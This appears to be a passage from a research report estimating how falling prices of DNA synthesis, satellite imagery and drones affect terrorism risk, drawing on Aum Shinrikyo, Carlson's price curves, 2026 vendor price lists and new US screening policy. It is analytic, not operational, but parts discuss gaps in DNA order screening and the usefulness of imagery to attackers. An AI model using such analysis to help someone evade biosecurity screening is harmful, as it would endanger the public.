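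Forecasts of the harm from such an attack had ranged even more widely. Most writers in the Jewish Virtual Library review expected chemical weapons to cause between hundreds and a few thousand casualties, but one predicted in 1980 that a single attack on a city would kill millions. For the same weapon and budget, the cost per casualty would be about a thousand times lower if calculated from the millions rather than the thousands.

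Danzig and his colleagues traced many of the failures to people. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker knows, and Aum gave important jobs to loyal members instead of recruiting the best specialists. Secrecy made it harder to get help, and accidents injured some of the cult's own people. More money would not have solved most of these problems. Still, Aum kept going through years of failure, and Danzig and his colleagues compare such efforts to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

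Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that officials and analysts had systematically exaggerated the risk of bioterrorism, largely by treating a society's vulnerability as evidence of a threat. A government exercise might assume that terrorists already have a highly effective agent and know how to release it. The simulated casualties can be enormous, but the exercise provides no evidence that any group could obtain such an agent and learn to release it. Leitenberg instead judged groups' capabilities by what they had done, including Aum's failures and al-Qaeda's early, rudimentary efforts.

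He also warned that the exaggeration could itself do harm. A journalist who bought a computer in Kabul found on it a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to make. The group then started a small programme. If claims of cheapness attract people who would not otherwise have considered such weapons, a figure like $1 per square kilometre can lead to more attempts even though it is wrong.

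### Was money the binding constraint?

Cost probably wasn't the limiting factor for most of the plots in these records. When an attack costs less than $10,000 and attackers can pay for it out of wages and loans, nearly every group that wants to carry it out can already afford it. Halving the cost would then add few attackers, because something else, perhaps police work or a shortage of willing people, is limiting their number.

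*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (2012), by Aaron Clauset and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, supports this indirectly by studying groups instead of plots. It analysed attacks around the world from 1968 to 2008. Groups attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but the number of people killed in each attack was independent of the group's size and experience. Large organizations killed more people in total because they attacked more often, and an attack by a small group was as likely to be very deadly as one by a large group.

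This pattern would be surprising if money or manpower reliably made attacks deadlier, since larger groups tend to have more of both. It suggests that resources mostly affect how many attacks a group attempts. But size is only a rough proxy for budget, and a rich group may spend its extra money on propaganda, salaries or territory. The pattern also can't show what would happen if a group put all its resources into a single attack.

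Few groups seem to have tried to kill as many people as they could. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, telephoned warnings before many of its bombings because heavy civilian casualties reduced its support. Al-Qaeda's annual spending before 2001 would have paid for hundreds of attacks at the price of the Bali bombings, yet it carried out only a handful. Restraint may explain this, but trustworthy recruits were also scarce, and every extra plot increased the risk of exposure. Jenkins later revised his view, writing after September 11 that many terrorists now wanted both the audience and the deaths.

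The cost records show what attackers paid for the attacks they chose to carry out. A group that wanted only to kill might pay less per death than the records suggest, or it might attempt something so ambitious that it spent a great deal and, like Aum, achieved little.

Samples of plots also have a selection effect, because they leave out people who could not afford an attack and include people who planned a simple attack because they could afford nothing more. We would therefore expect a record full of cheap plots even if money were the only thing preventing expensive ones. Oftedal's figures show that money seldom prevented the kind of attack that the cells she studied were planning. To learn whether it prevents other kinds, we have to look at groups that had plenty of money, and Aum is the best-documented case. Its failures suggest that money was not enough, but they come from one organization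 with an unusual leader and very odd management.

### Rare, very large attacks

The records cover common attacks, mostly with bombs, guns and knives, so someone could accept all of this and still worry about a catastrophe of a kind that has not happened yet. A sample of 40 plots doesn't provide much evidence about such an event. If 7% of all plots were of some particular type, a random sample of 40 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them. A type that made up one plot in 1,000 would be missing from 96% of such samples.

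Yet the rare type could account for almost all of the expected harm. Suppose that 999 plots kill an average of ten people each and one other plot kills a million. The rare plot then causes 99% of the deaths. If all the plots cost about the same, a study that missed the rare one would get the typical cost of a plot right but overestimate the average cost per death by a factor of about 100. The error would remain large even if the rare plot cost far more than the others. If each ordinary plot cost $10,000 and the rare one cost $10 million, the average cost per death would be $1,000 for the ordinary plots and about $20 for all the plots together.

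This reply is correct about the statistics, but it can be used to defend almost any fear. An attack that has never happened is missing from the record whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and Leitenberg complained that people had filled such gaps with assumptions. Anyone arguing for the higher probability needs other support, such as evidence that a step Aum failed at has become easier.

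Money could still matter in such an attack because it pays for failed attempts. Aum could fund years of unsuccessful work and start again each time, but a group with $10,000 could not have continued after the first setback. If failed attempts became cheap enough, poorer groups could afford to persist as Aum did, although they would still need the people, the secrecy and the time to learn from what went wrong.

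## Price surveys of DNA synthesis

In Robert Carlson's price series, the price of made-to-order genes fell from $25 per base in 1999 to $0.02 in 2017. Writers on catastrophic risk often quote falls of this size, but the data behind them are sparse, and the prices on vendors' current lists are very different from those at the end of the series.

### How Carlson built the curves

When Carlson started collecting prices in 2000, hardly anyone published them. He telephoned people to ask how much time and effort they were putting in, and searched journal articles and technical notes for figures on instrument performance. *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* presented the first curves in 2003. As Carlson recalls, one reviewer complained of being "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". No earlier paper had collected such data. For the price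 of writing DNA, he still relies mostly on surveys and interviews, and says he would be delighted if someone with more resources built a better data set. He stopped tracking the cost of reading DNA long ago, because the US National Institutes of Health began to publish it.

His price chart has separate lines for reading DNA, which biologists call sequencing, and for writing it. Writing gets two lines because manufacturers sell both oligonucleotides, or oligos, which are short single strands, and whole genes, which they assemble from oligos. These are some of his figures, in dollars per base:

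| Year | Reading | Oligos | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2009 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.0000016 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.0000000016 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Between 2003 and 2014, reading DNA became about 31,000 times cheaper, synthetic genes 27 times and oligos two and a half times. The 2017 price for reading looks wrong. In Carlson's full table, the price falls a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015 and then stays the same. At that price, the three billion letters of a human genome would cost about $5, or about $144 if a machine read every letter the usual thirty times. Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines, was advertising a $1,000 genome in 2014. The drop is probably an error or a change of unit. Units are easy to confuse because the US National Institutes of Health publishes one cost series for raw output and another for finished genomes.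 *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (Carlson, 2014) says the cost per base differs between them by a couple of orders of magnitude.

Carlson also tracks productivity in bases per person per day, which combines the speed of the machines with the number that one worker can run. In 2007 he put it at 200 million bases for reading DNA and 2.5 million for writing it. Carlson (2007), in *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity*, notes that the writing figure would require 16 machines at $300,000 each, or almost $5 million of equipment per worker. These machines would produce short single strands, and he could not estimate the cost of turning them into genes because firms kept it secret.

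*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson's latest update, still does not extend the synthesis line on the productivity chart. Carlson writes that no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance figures have come out since 2008. He assumes that manufacturers' private machines have improved a great deal, but outsiders can't measure them. His claim about instruments is hard to reconcile with his 2022 mention of "new boxes" that might be on sale, whose productivity he had not worked out. It is safer to conclude that nobody has published comparable figures.

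The update's prices are even less certain for array synthesis, the cheapest way of writing DNA. The older column method makes each oligo separately and in fairly large amounts, whereas an array makes 100,000 or more different oligos at once, in tiny amounts, on one surface. Carlson reports that claimed prices for array oligos range from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base. The same range appeared in the caption of a January 2018 chart on the Planetary Technologies website. In *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market* he picks $0.0001 "for the sake of expediency" and says that he does not know the true average. A price that halved every two years would take about 13 years to cross this hundredfold range, so any halving time calculated for array oligos means little.

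### Why reading and writing diverged

Demand for DNA sequencing grew as the price fell, because there is always another genome to read. Cheaper synthesis does not create demand in the same way. A company that wants bacteria to make a drug needs many versions of a gene while it is experimenting, but once it has the right one, the bacteria copy it and the company doesn't need to buy more. Carlson contrasts this with computer chips in *On DNA and Transistors*, written around 2016. Each new generation of device needs more transistors than the last, so chipmakers could cut the price per transistor for decades and still take in more money every year. DNA makers cut the price per base, but their total revenue hardly grew.

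The resulting market was small. GenScript, a large maker of synthetic genes, hired the consultancy Frost & Sullivan to survey it before selling shares to the public. The survey valued the world's gene orders in 2014 at $137 million and its oligo orders at $241 million. Carlson had guessed $350 million and $700 million, so the size of the industry was uncertain by a factor of two or three. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands Gets Harder*, Emily Leproust, who runs the California manufacturer Twist Bioscience, estimated that the whole industry made about 3 billion base pairs a year, roughly one human genome's worth. For comparison, Carlson's 2025 update describes a single sequencing machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year.

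A small market gives investors little reason to pay for a new way of making DNA. Carlson expected in 2014 that oligos would not get much cheaper until somebody removed the human labour or replaced the chemistry the whole industry used. *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* (Carlson, 2018) attributes the rapid improvement in reading DNA to competition between several technologies, as well as between companies. The price of reading stalled between 2012 and 2014, when Illumina had no serious competitor and therefore no reason to cut it.

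In 2014, Carlson changed "cost" to "price" on his charts. The difference had not mattered to him while both were falling by as much as a factor of ten in a year. He also told readers that prices had "stopped falling precipitously", and that they could politely point to the data if anyone claimed the decline was exponential.

### What a base pair costs in 2026

Vendors price genes by the base pair, which is one letter of DNA and its partner on the opposite strand. In November 2026, Twist's *Gene Synthesis* price list listed gene fragments from $0.07 per base pair and clonal genes from $0.09. Fragments are loose pieces of DNA that may contain errors. For a clonal gene, the company inserts the DNA into a carrier that cells can copy and checks that every letter is correct. Elegen cut its prices in January 2026 and now also starts at $0.07. Life Science Biotechnology's *Gene Fragments* page lists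 genes at $0.18 to $0.20 for most lengths.

BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) collected entry prices from four vendors' pages in August: $0.07 at Twist, $0.08 at Quintara Biosciences, and $0.15 at both GenScript and Bio Basic. The index gives the median as $0.11. *Bio Basic, on its own published figures* (2026) records that Bio Basic's price was a flash-sale price, so it may not last.

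The vendor with the lowest price per base pair is not always the cheapest for a particular order. At Twist, a fragment of 1,000 base pairs costs $70, and the same sequence as a clonal gene costs at least $125 ($90 plus at least $35 for cloning). At GenScript's rate of $0.15 per base pair, the gene would cost $150, but *GenScript, on its own published figures* (2026) also lists constructs at a flat rate from $89, cloning included. GenScript might therefore be cheaper for this order, even though its price per base pair is about twice Twist's.

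Length also complicates the comparison. Twist charges $35 for any fragment of 300 to 500 base pairs, or nearly $0.12 per base pair for the shortest and $0.07 for the longest. Long clonal genes with difficult sequences cost $0.23 per base pair. Carlson's 2014 explanation for the flat rates was that rent, insurance and wages had come to outweigh materials, so a short oligo cost about the same to make whatever its length. He added that part of the fall in gene prices came from vendors selling smaller pieces, which left customers to assemble them and bear the labor cost.

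Prices also depend on the size of the seller and the buyer. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that uses synthetic DNA in bulk, attributes low prices to automation and miniaturized reactions, which save money only at large scale. It says that a researcher in an ordinary laboratory can't compete. Large buyers also get discounts. In a draft proposal to Pennsylvania State University for 2024 and 2025, GenScript offered 20% off gene fragments that it listed at $0.07 to $0.08. The university would have paid about $0.06, less than any of the public entry prices for 2026.

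A price can also stay the same while the product improves. Twist's entry prices were already $0.07 and $0.09 in its 2020 prospectus, *Synthetic biology products*. Fragments then took six to nine business days, could be up to 1,800 base pairs long and had about one error per 3,000 base pairs. Now they take two to four days, can be up to 5,000 base pairs long and have about one error per 7,500. If errors fall at random, a copy of an 1,800-base-pair fragment had a 55% chance of being perfect in 2020 and has a 79% chance now. To find a perfect copy, a customer would have had to test an average of 1.8 copies in 2020 and would have to test 1.3 now. The quality-adjusted price has clearly fallen, but nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

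### One halving time or several

GenScript's prospectus gave its 2014 price for genes as $0.34 per base pair. Carlson thought this "much too high" and suggested that the figure counted both strands, which would make it $0.17 per base. If he was just converting units, $0.34 is the right figure to compare with the 2026 prices, which are also per base pair. But he often writes "per base" when quoting prices for double-stranded products, so he may have meant that customers paid about $0.17 per base pair, compared with $0.07 to $0.15 now.

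For each pair of prices, the halving time in years is:

| Price in 2014 | $0.07 in 2026 | $0.11 in 2026 | $0.15 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.34 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| $0.17 | 9.4 | 19 | 66 |

The shortest and longest halving times differ by a factor of more than 12, though all six are based on prices quoted in good faith. The best-matched pair is probably GenScript's older price of $0.34 and its current $0.15, since both come from the same company and refer to whole genes. They give a halving time of about ten years, which may still be too short. The older figure seems to be an average over everything GenScript sold, while the newer one is an entry price, so the average has probably fallen by less.

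With other starting prices, the decline disappears. Around 2016 Carlson thought that the company Gen9 might be shipping genes at $0.07, although he knew of nobody outside universities who paid so little. The cheapest genes are no cheaper than that about ten years later, and the lowest advertised price is more than three times the $0.02 in his own table for 2017. The $0.02 may be a price that very large customers negotiated, which would make the comparison with a public price list unfair, but his table doesn't list the buyers.

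The 22-month halving time for genes between 2009 and 2017 also depends on the last entries in that table. If the series stopped in 2014, the halving time would be 3.6 years. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson wrote that gene prices were falling by only about 5% a year, which implies a halving time of more than 13 years. If the price had started at $0.34 per base pair in 2014 and followed the 15-month halving time in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a base pair would now cost less than a twentieth of a cent, about 1/160 of the cheapest advertised price.

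### Prices below cost

Carlson's warning that DNA often sells for less than it costs to make still partly applies. Twist lost $77.7 million on revenue of $376.6 million in its 2025 financial year, according to the Associated Press' *Twist Bioscience* (2025). It would have broken even if it had charged about 21% more for everything and kept all its customers, which would have raised its price of $0.07 per base pair to about $0.085.

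Twist Bioscience (2025) reported a gross margin of 50.7%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. Across all its products, the company charges about twice what they cost to make, and its loss comes from research, sales and administration. Whether its DNA sells "below cost" depends on whether those expenses count. The company could go without them for a month or two, but not for a decade, so investors are still paying for part of what customers receive.

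The margin is also a rare indication of production cost. It was 42.6% the year before, so direct costs fell from about 57 cents per dollar of sales to 49. If prices and the product mix had stayed the same, this would mean that production became 14% cheaper in a year. The mix did change, and Twist sells many products besides genes, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, Twist's production costs may be falling fairly quickly even though its entry price has not changed since 2020.

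### What the price can indicate about misuse

DNA is only one of many inputs, even for the legitimate biologists who buy the most of it. Carlson described a customer who had bought and assembled an enormous amount of DNA and who said that another tenfold fall in price would let him outsource all assembly. Carlson replied that the man needed the DNA to work inside a particular organism, and that most of the cost lay in getting it there and testing the result. Someone who wanted to cause harm would face similar costs, with fewer people to ask for help, and Aum's record suggests that skill would be a bigger obstacle than money.

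The price curve is better evidence about access. When synthetic DNA gets cheaper and arrives faster, more laboratories order it and more people learn to use it, which could slowly increase the number of people with relevant experience. Counting customers or trained staff might measure that growth, which price data can't do.

The list price also omits the risk of being caught, which only a malicious buyer faces. Many suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. This at most delays an honest customer's order. Suppose a malicious buyer places a $100 order, the supplier has a 1% chance of reporting it, and the buyer would pay $1 million to avoid arrest. The expected cost is then $10,100, of which only $100 appears in the price list. Halving the price of DNA would save this buyer $50, while raising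 the chance of a report to 2% would add $10,000 to the expected cost. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different for the list price to matter more than the screening.

Screening was voluntary in the United States until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that ties it to federal research funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

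NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This gap matters for prices because screening costs money. A person needs about as long to review a flagged order for $100 as one for $5,000, so the cost of screening grows relative to the price as DNA gets cheaper. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A low price can therefore reflect better manufacturing or less screening, and a price index does not distinguish between the two. If every supplier had to screen, prices might rise slightly while the world became safer.

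In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked in an open letter for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills to require it are pending in both chambers of Congress. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), and Britain and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

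Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, also weaken the price signal. A laboratory that owns one pays for the machine and chemicals, so its output doesn't appear in surveys of prices per base pair. Carlson's price curves would not show it if these machines became much cheaper. The new policy requires the machines it covers to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this applies only to new machines. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, quotes her concern about the many already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange but don't have to. She also notes that researchers can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

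Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to achieve by 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, while legitimate buyers keep cheap and easy access. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also want to prevent bad actors from working out which suppliers might let an order through. If they succeed, nobody will be able to look up how much screening adds to a malicious buyer's costs, so anyone modelling the cost of an attempt will have to use a wide range.

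### AI design tools and demand

Around 2016 Carlson doubted that demand for genes could grow by 20% a year, because he could think of few customers who were learning to design them that quickly. AI has since created some such customers. A model can propose thousands of candidate proteins in the time a person takes to design one, and someone has to make and test the promising ones. Developers of these models also want experimental data to train them on. Twist Bioscience (2026) announced in September that it would supply antibody measurements for AI models run by the drug company Eli Lilly.

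AI-driven discovery already has a large effect on DNA orders. Twist Bioscience told investors that orders from customers doing this work grew by more than $25 million in its 2025 financial year, and that it expected them to at least double in 2026. Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience* reports that the company's gene shipments rose 56% in a year. This growth weakens Carlson's argument that the market must stay small because a finished product needs only one copy of its gene. The search for a product now uses far more DNA than before, and it may continue indefinitely if it relies on a model that needs fresh data.

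Under Wright's law, the extra volume should bring costs down. So far Twist has used its gains to deliver faster, reduce errors and improve its margin, and its entry price has stayed at seven cents. Elegen's price cut suggests that competition could quickly lower that price. If it does, the next steep fall in price may be due in large part to drug companies' spending on AI, and would not by itself be evidence that harmful work had become easier.

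AI also makes orders harder for suppliers to screen, because a designed protein may look unlike anything in nature and so be harder to judge against a list of known threats. Monrad and colleagues think many current screening protocols need patches because of AI, and they support work on algorithms that can handle designed sequences and on checks for shorter ones. NTI wants Congress to authorize the US standards agency, NIST, to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. NIST's duties under the November policy already depend on funding that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* was uncertain.

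## Catalogue prices of satellite imagery

Nobody seems to publish a continuous price index for commercial satellite imagery, but old price lists from different sellers together give a rough series. Sellers usually quote two prices per square kilometre, a lower one for existing images from the archive and a higher one for new images that the customer commissions.

Around 2000, the IKONOS satellite began supplying commercial images at one-metre resolution. Aviation Week's *Space Imaging charging by the square kilometer for one-meter data* gives the opening prices as $12 to $44 per square kilometre. A reseller's list, GEMI's *One-meter Satellite Imagery* (2000), priced colour images at $20, or $61 for the version with the most accurate map positions. DigitalGlobe then cut its price for colour images taken by its sharper QuickBird satellite from $37.50 to $30, according to SpaceDaily's *DigitalGlobe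 Cuts Prices For Satellite Imagery* (2002). The Nature Conservancy's *Instrument profile* (2005) gives their October 2004 prices as $24 from the archive and $28 new.

The recent prices come from two lists by the American reseller Land Info, *Buying Satellite Imagery* (2023) and Land Info (2026), and one by the online marketplace SkyFi, *Pricing* (2025). The table gives prices for colour imagery in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The last two columns show the price multiplied by the smallest area the seller would accept.

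| Date | Resolution | Archive, per km² | New, per km² | Smallest archive order | Smallest new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 m | $20 | $20 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| May 2002 | 0.6 m | $30 | not given | $750 | not given |
| October 2004 | 0.6 m | $24 | $28 | $600 | $1,792 |
| July 2023 | 0.5 m | $17.50 | $27.50 | $438 | $2,750 |
| August 2025 | 0.31–0.5 m | $8 | $12 | $40 | $300 |
| January 2026 | 0.5 m | $15 | $25 | $375 | $625 |

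The halving time for the price of new images depends almost entirely on which recent seller is used. Starting from $28 in 2004, the price halves about every 17 years if the comparison is SkyFi's $12, and every 130 years if it is Land Info's $25.

QuickBird allows a closer comparison because Land Info still sells its archive. The colour images that cost $30 in 2002 now cost $15, so the price has halved once in nearly 24 years, or about once every 13 years after inflation. Even this comparison is inexact, because a customer in 2002 could buy a recent view of a city, while a customer today can get only a historical one, since QuickBird no longer takes pictures.

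Some prices have not fallen. Between Land Info's 2023 and 2026 lists, the price of 30 cm archive colour images rose from $22.50 to $25.50, and the price of 50 cm images from the European company Airbus stayed at $12.50. But the price of Airbus's 1.5 m archive images fell from $4.75 to $2.50.

The cost of the smallest order has fallen much faster than the price per square kilometre. Between the 2000 and 2025 lists, the archive price per square kilometre fell by a factor of 2.5 and the price of the smallest archive order fell by a factor of 50. Land Info cut its price for new 50 cm images by only 9% between 2023 and 2026, but it also cut the minimum area from 100 square kilometres to 25, which took 77% off the cheapest order. Smaller minimum orders make little difference to a mining company surveying a province, but they matter to buyers interested in one site, which includes most small buyers,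 harmless or not.

Large customers often subscribe instead. In 2024 public bodies in Britain could buy a year's access to new images from SkySat, a group of satellites run by the American company Planet Labs. The options included 2,500 square kilometres on flexible terms for £27,000 (£10.80 per square kilometre) and 500 square kilometres with assured collection for £18,000 (£36 per square kilometre). SkyFi charges $12 per square kilometre on ordinary terms and $1,000 for an assured 25-square-kilometre scene, or $40 per square kilometre. In both cases assured collection costs about 3.3 times as much per square kilometre, so customers who choose it pay much of the price for the certainty of getting the image.

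At coarser resolutions, the price has fallen to zero. The Government of Canada's *Satellite Remote Sensing Services Fees Order, 1987* (1987) set a fee of $3,600 for a raw scene from the Thematic Mapper, an instrument on the American Landsat satellites. One scene covered 32,000 square kilometres, so the fee was about 11 cents per square kilometre, but nobody could buy just one square kilometre. Geopera's *How Much Does Satellite Imagery Cost in 2026?* notes that Landsat images at 30 m and European Sentinel-2 images at 10 m are now free. A fall to zero has no halving time and cannot be plotted on a logarithmic chart. Ten-metre pixels are good enough to follow crops or floods, but too coarse to make out a lorry.

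### The same price for a better picture

Satellite imagery is a clear example of why a price may need adjusting for quality. Suppose a seller charges $20 per square kilometre for a new image, and still charges $20 after replacing its satellite with a better one. The first satellite matches IKONOS, which had one-metre resolution and could revisit a place about every three days, according to *IKONOS-2*, an entry in the US government's data catalogue. The second resembles WorldView-3, launched in 2014. Land Info's *WorldView-3 30cm Global High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* gives its resolution as 31 cm and its average revisit time as less than a day, rounded here to one day.

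| What the customer is buying | First satellite | Second satellite |
|---|---|---|
| One picture of one km² | $20 | $20 |
| One million pixels | $20 | $1.92 |
| A monthly picture of a 25 km² site for a year | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Every possible picture of that site for a year | $61,000 | $183,000 |

The price of satellite imagery has stayed flat, fallen by 90% or tripled, depending on the unit it is measured in. A forester who only needs to see where the trees end has gained almost nothing, but someone who needs a picture taken today has gained a great deal, because the first satellite could not have supplied one on two days out of three.

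Statisticians would try to settle this by measuring how much more customers pay for sharper images. On Land Info's 2026 list, a new image costs $25 at 50 cm and $32.50 at 30 cm, so customers pay 30% more for 2.8 times as many pixels. If the same relationship held from one metre to 31 cm, the flat $20 price would amount to a quality-adjusted fall of about 45%. The gap is wider for archive images, from $15 to $25.50, and using those prices gives a fall of about 70%. Neither figure accounts for the more frequent satellite visits, which might matter more than sharpness to someone planning an attack.

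### Licences, delays and refusals

The catalogue price buys a limited right to use an image. Land Info's default licence for images from Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, covers a single user. New 30 cm images of certain high-demand places carry an 80% surcharge, which would raise the price from $32.50 to $58.50 per square kilometre. Geopera, which also sells imagery, says processing fees are 30% to 80% of the price at most providers, though it has an interest in making its competitors look expensive.

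Sellers also choose their customers. Vantor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it sells nothing to Chinese entities and limits requests for areas where American and allied forces are operating.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran showed how quickly access to satellite imagery can change. Planet first held back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. In March it lengthened the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*) and extended it to all of Iran. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the company as saying that adversaries might use the images to target allied personnel and civilians. On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). Compliance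 was voluntary, and Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

None of this would appear in a price index. A two-week delay leaves the price per square kilometre unchanged but makes an image nearly useless for finding a ship or an aircraft that has since moved. The same image still shows which buildings have collapsed, so a delay can hinder an attacker more than it hinders a researcher counting ruined houses. Indefinite withholding denies images to both. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes it from the perspective of reporters, who also lost access.

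The restrictions also did not stop other suppliers from operating. *From Imagery to Targeting* (Lieber Institute, 2026) recounts that MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, published images and analysis of American force movements during the war. Planet told The Philadelphia Inquirer that MizarVision was not a customer and that the images had not come from Planet's satellites. In May the US government sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, Earth Eye and Chang Guang Satellite Technology, for supplying imagery that it said had enabled Iranian strikes on American forces.

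Iran is a state with its own means of getting images, but smaller armed groups have allegedly had the same help. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank, China's commercial satellite sector supported the Wagner mercenary group in Ukraine and the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the United States has accused Chang Guang in both cases and that the company denies it. If the accusations are true, these groups had to find a willing supplier, and it is unclear whether they paid anything close to a catalogue price.

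### Does cheaper imagery lead to more attacks?

After September 11, American agencies took maps and other location data off their websites in case terrorists used them. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency commissioned the main study of whether this helped, *Mapping the Risks*. Its conclusion is the title of a 2004 RAND publication, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*.

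The researchers first used a range of imagined attacks to work out what attackers would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and identified 629 datasets that seemed likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. RAND judged that fewer than 6% of these could be useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none was so critical that an attack would be impossible without it. Finding a target was easy with or without the government's data. Planning an attack required detailed, recent information, which attackers were more likely to get by observing the site in person or from sources such as engineering textbooks.

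A lack of geographic data was therefore not what limited attackers. The researchers relied on their own judgement of how useful the data was, since they had no evidence comparing attacks made with and without it. They also studied federal data rather than commercial images, and attacks inside a country where anyone can drive past a power station. A group firing rockets at a military base across a border can't easily visit the target, so a recent image may be much more useful to it.

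RAND's test of whether information is available elsewhere remains more useful. By that test, Planet's restrictions would do the most good in places where no other supplier had equally recent pictures. Such places are probably becoming rarer, since China alone now has more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites, according to To Vima.

Most of the evidence on armed groups and public imagery is anecdotal. Ogle Earth's *Did Google censor Basra imagery?* (2007) discusses a newspaper report that insurgents in Basra, Iraq, had printouts from Google Earth. CNAS's blog post *Abu Muqawama Declares Jihad on Google Earth* (2009) asserts that Hamas and Hizballah had been using the program to plan rocket attacks on Israel. These accounts suggest that some attackers found the pictures convenient, but they can't show how many attacks would have failed, or never have happened, without them.

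Sharp pictures of different towns go online at different times, so a better test would compare the change in attacks after each release with the change over the same period in towns whose pictures are not yet online. Effect sizes from that kind of study are hard to find, and the result would not be obvious in advance. Mobile phones help insurgents coordinate, yet violence fell where coverage expanded in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, possibly because residents could more easily inform on insurgents. Imagery doesn't help residents do that, but it does help journalists, aid agencies and the defending army.

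### The labour cost of using pictures

The images also need to be analysed. Jamon Van Den Hoek, who maps war damage at the research group Conflict Ecology, told MERIP (2026) that his group has to rely on automated methods. Its software uses a long series of images of a place to predict what the next one should look like, then flags unexpected changes such as a damaged building.

Such analysis now has catalogue prices too. SkyFi charges $1 to $3 per square kilometre to detect changes, so checking a 25-square-kilometre image costs $25 to $75, compared with $300 for the image itself. It also charges $500 per radar scene to detect ships. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026), which cites ABC News, says that MizarVision's automatic labelling lets users identify bases and equipment in minutes rather than hours. This claim comes from unnamed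 defence officials through the trade press and includes no error rate, which matters because a person has to check any false alarms.

The share of costs that automation saves depends on the price of the images. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 sites a week and each check takes an analyst one hour. At 40 hours a week, that is 25 full-time jobs. If software cuts each check to five minutes, the work takes just over two. With free Sentinel-2 images, labour is almost the whole expense, so the total cost falls by a factor of about 12. With new images at $300 each and analysts at $50 an hour, the weekly cost falls only from $350,000 to about $304,000, a saving of 13%.

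## Battlefield records of what drones cost and achieve

The Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom, an early mass-market quadcopter, in January 2013 for $679. It had no camera, so aerial video required buying one separately, and GoPro's best model cost $400. In 2024 DJI released the Mini 4K, which has a built-in camera and about twice the flight time, for $299. The price of basic aerial video therefore fell from about $1,080 to $299 in eleven years, halving about every six years, before adjusting for inflation or better picture quality.

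Trade restrictions have had a clearer effect on which drones people can buy than on this price. DJI did not launch its 2025 flagship, the Mavic 4 Pro, in the United States, and in December 2025 US regulators stopped approving most new foreign-made drone models. Older models stayed on sale, so a price series based on them would not show the change.

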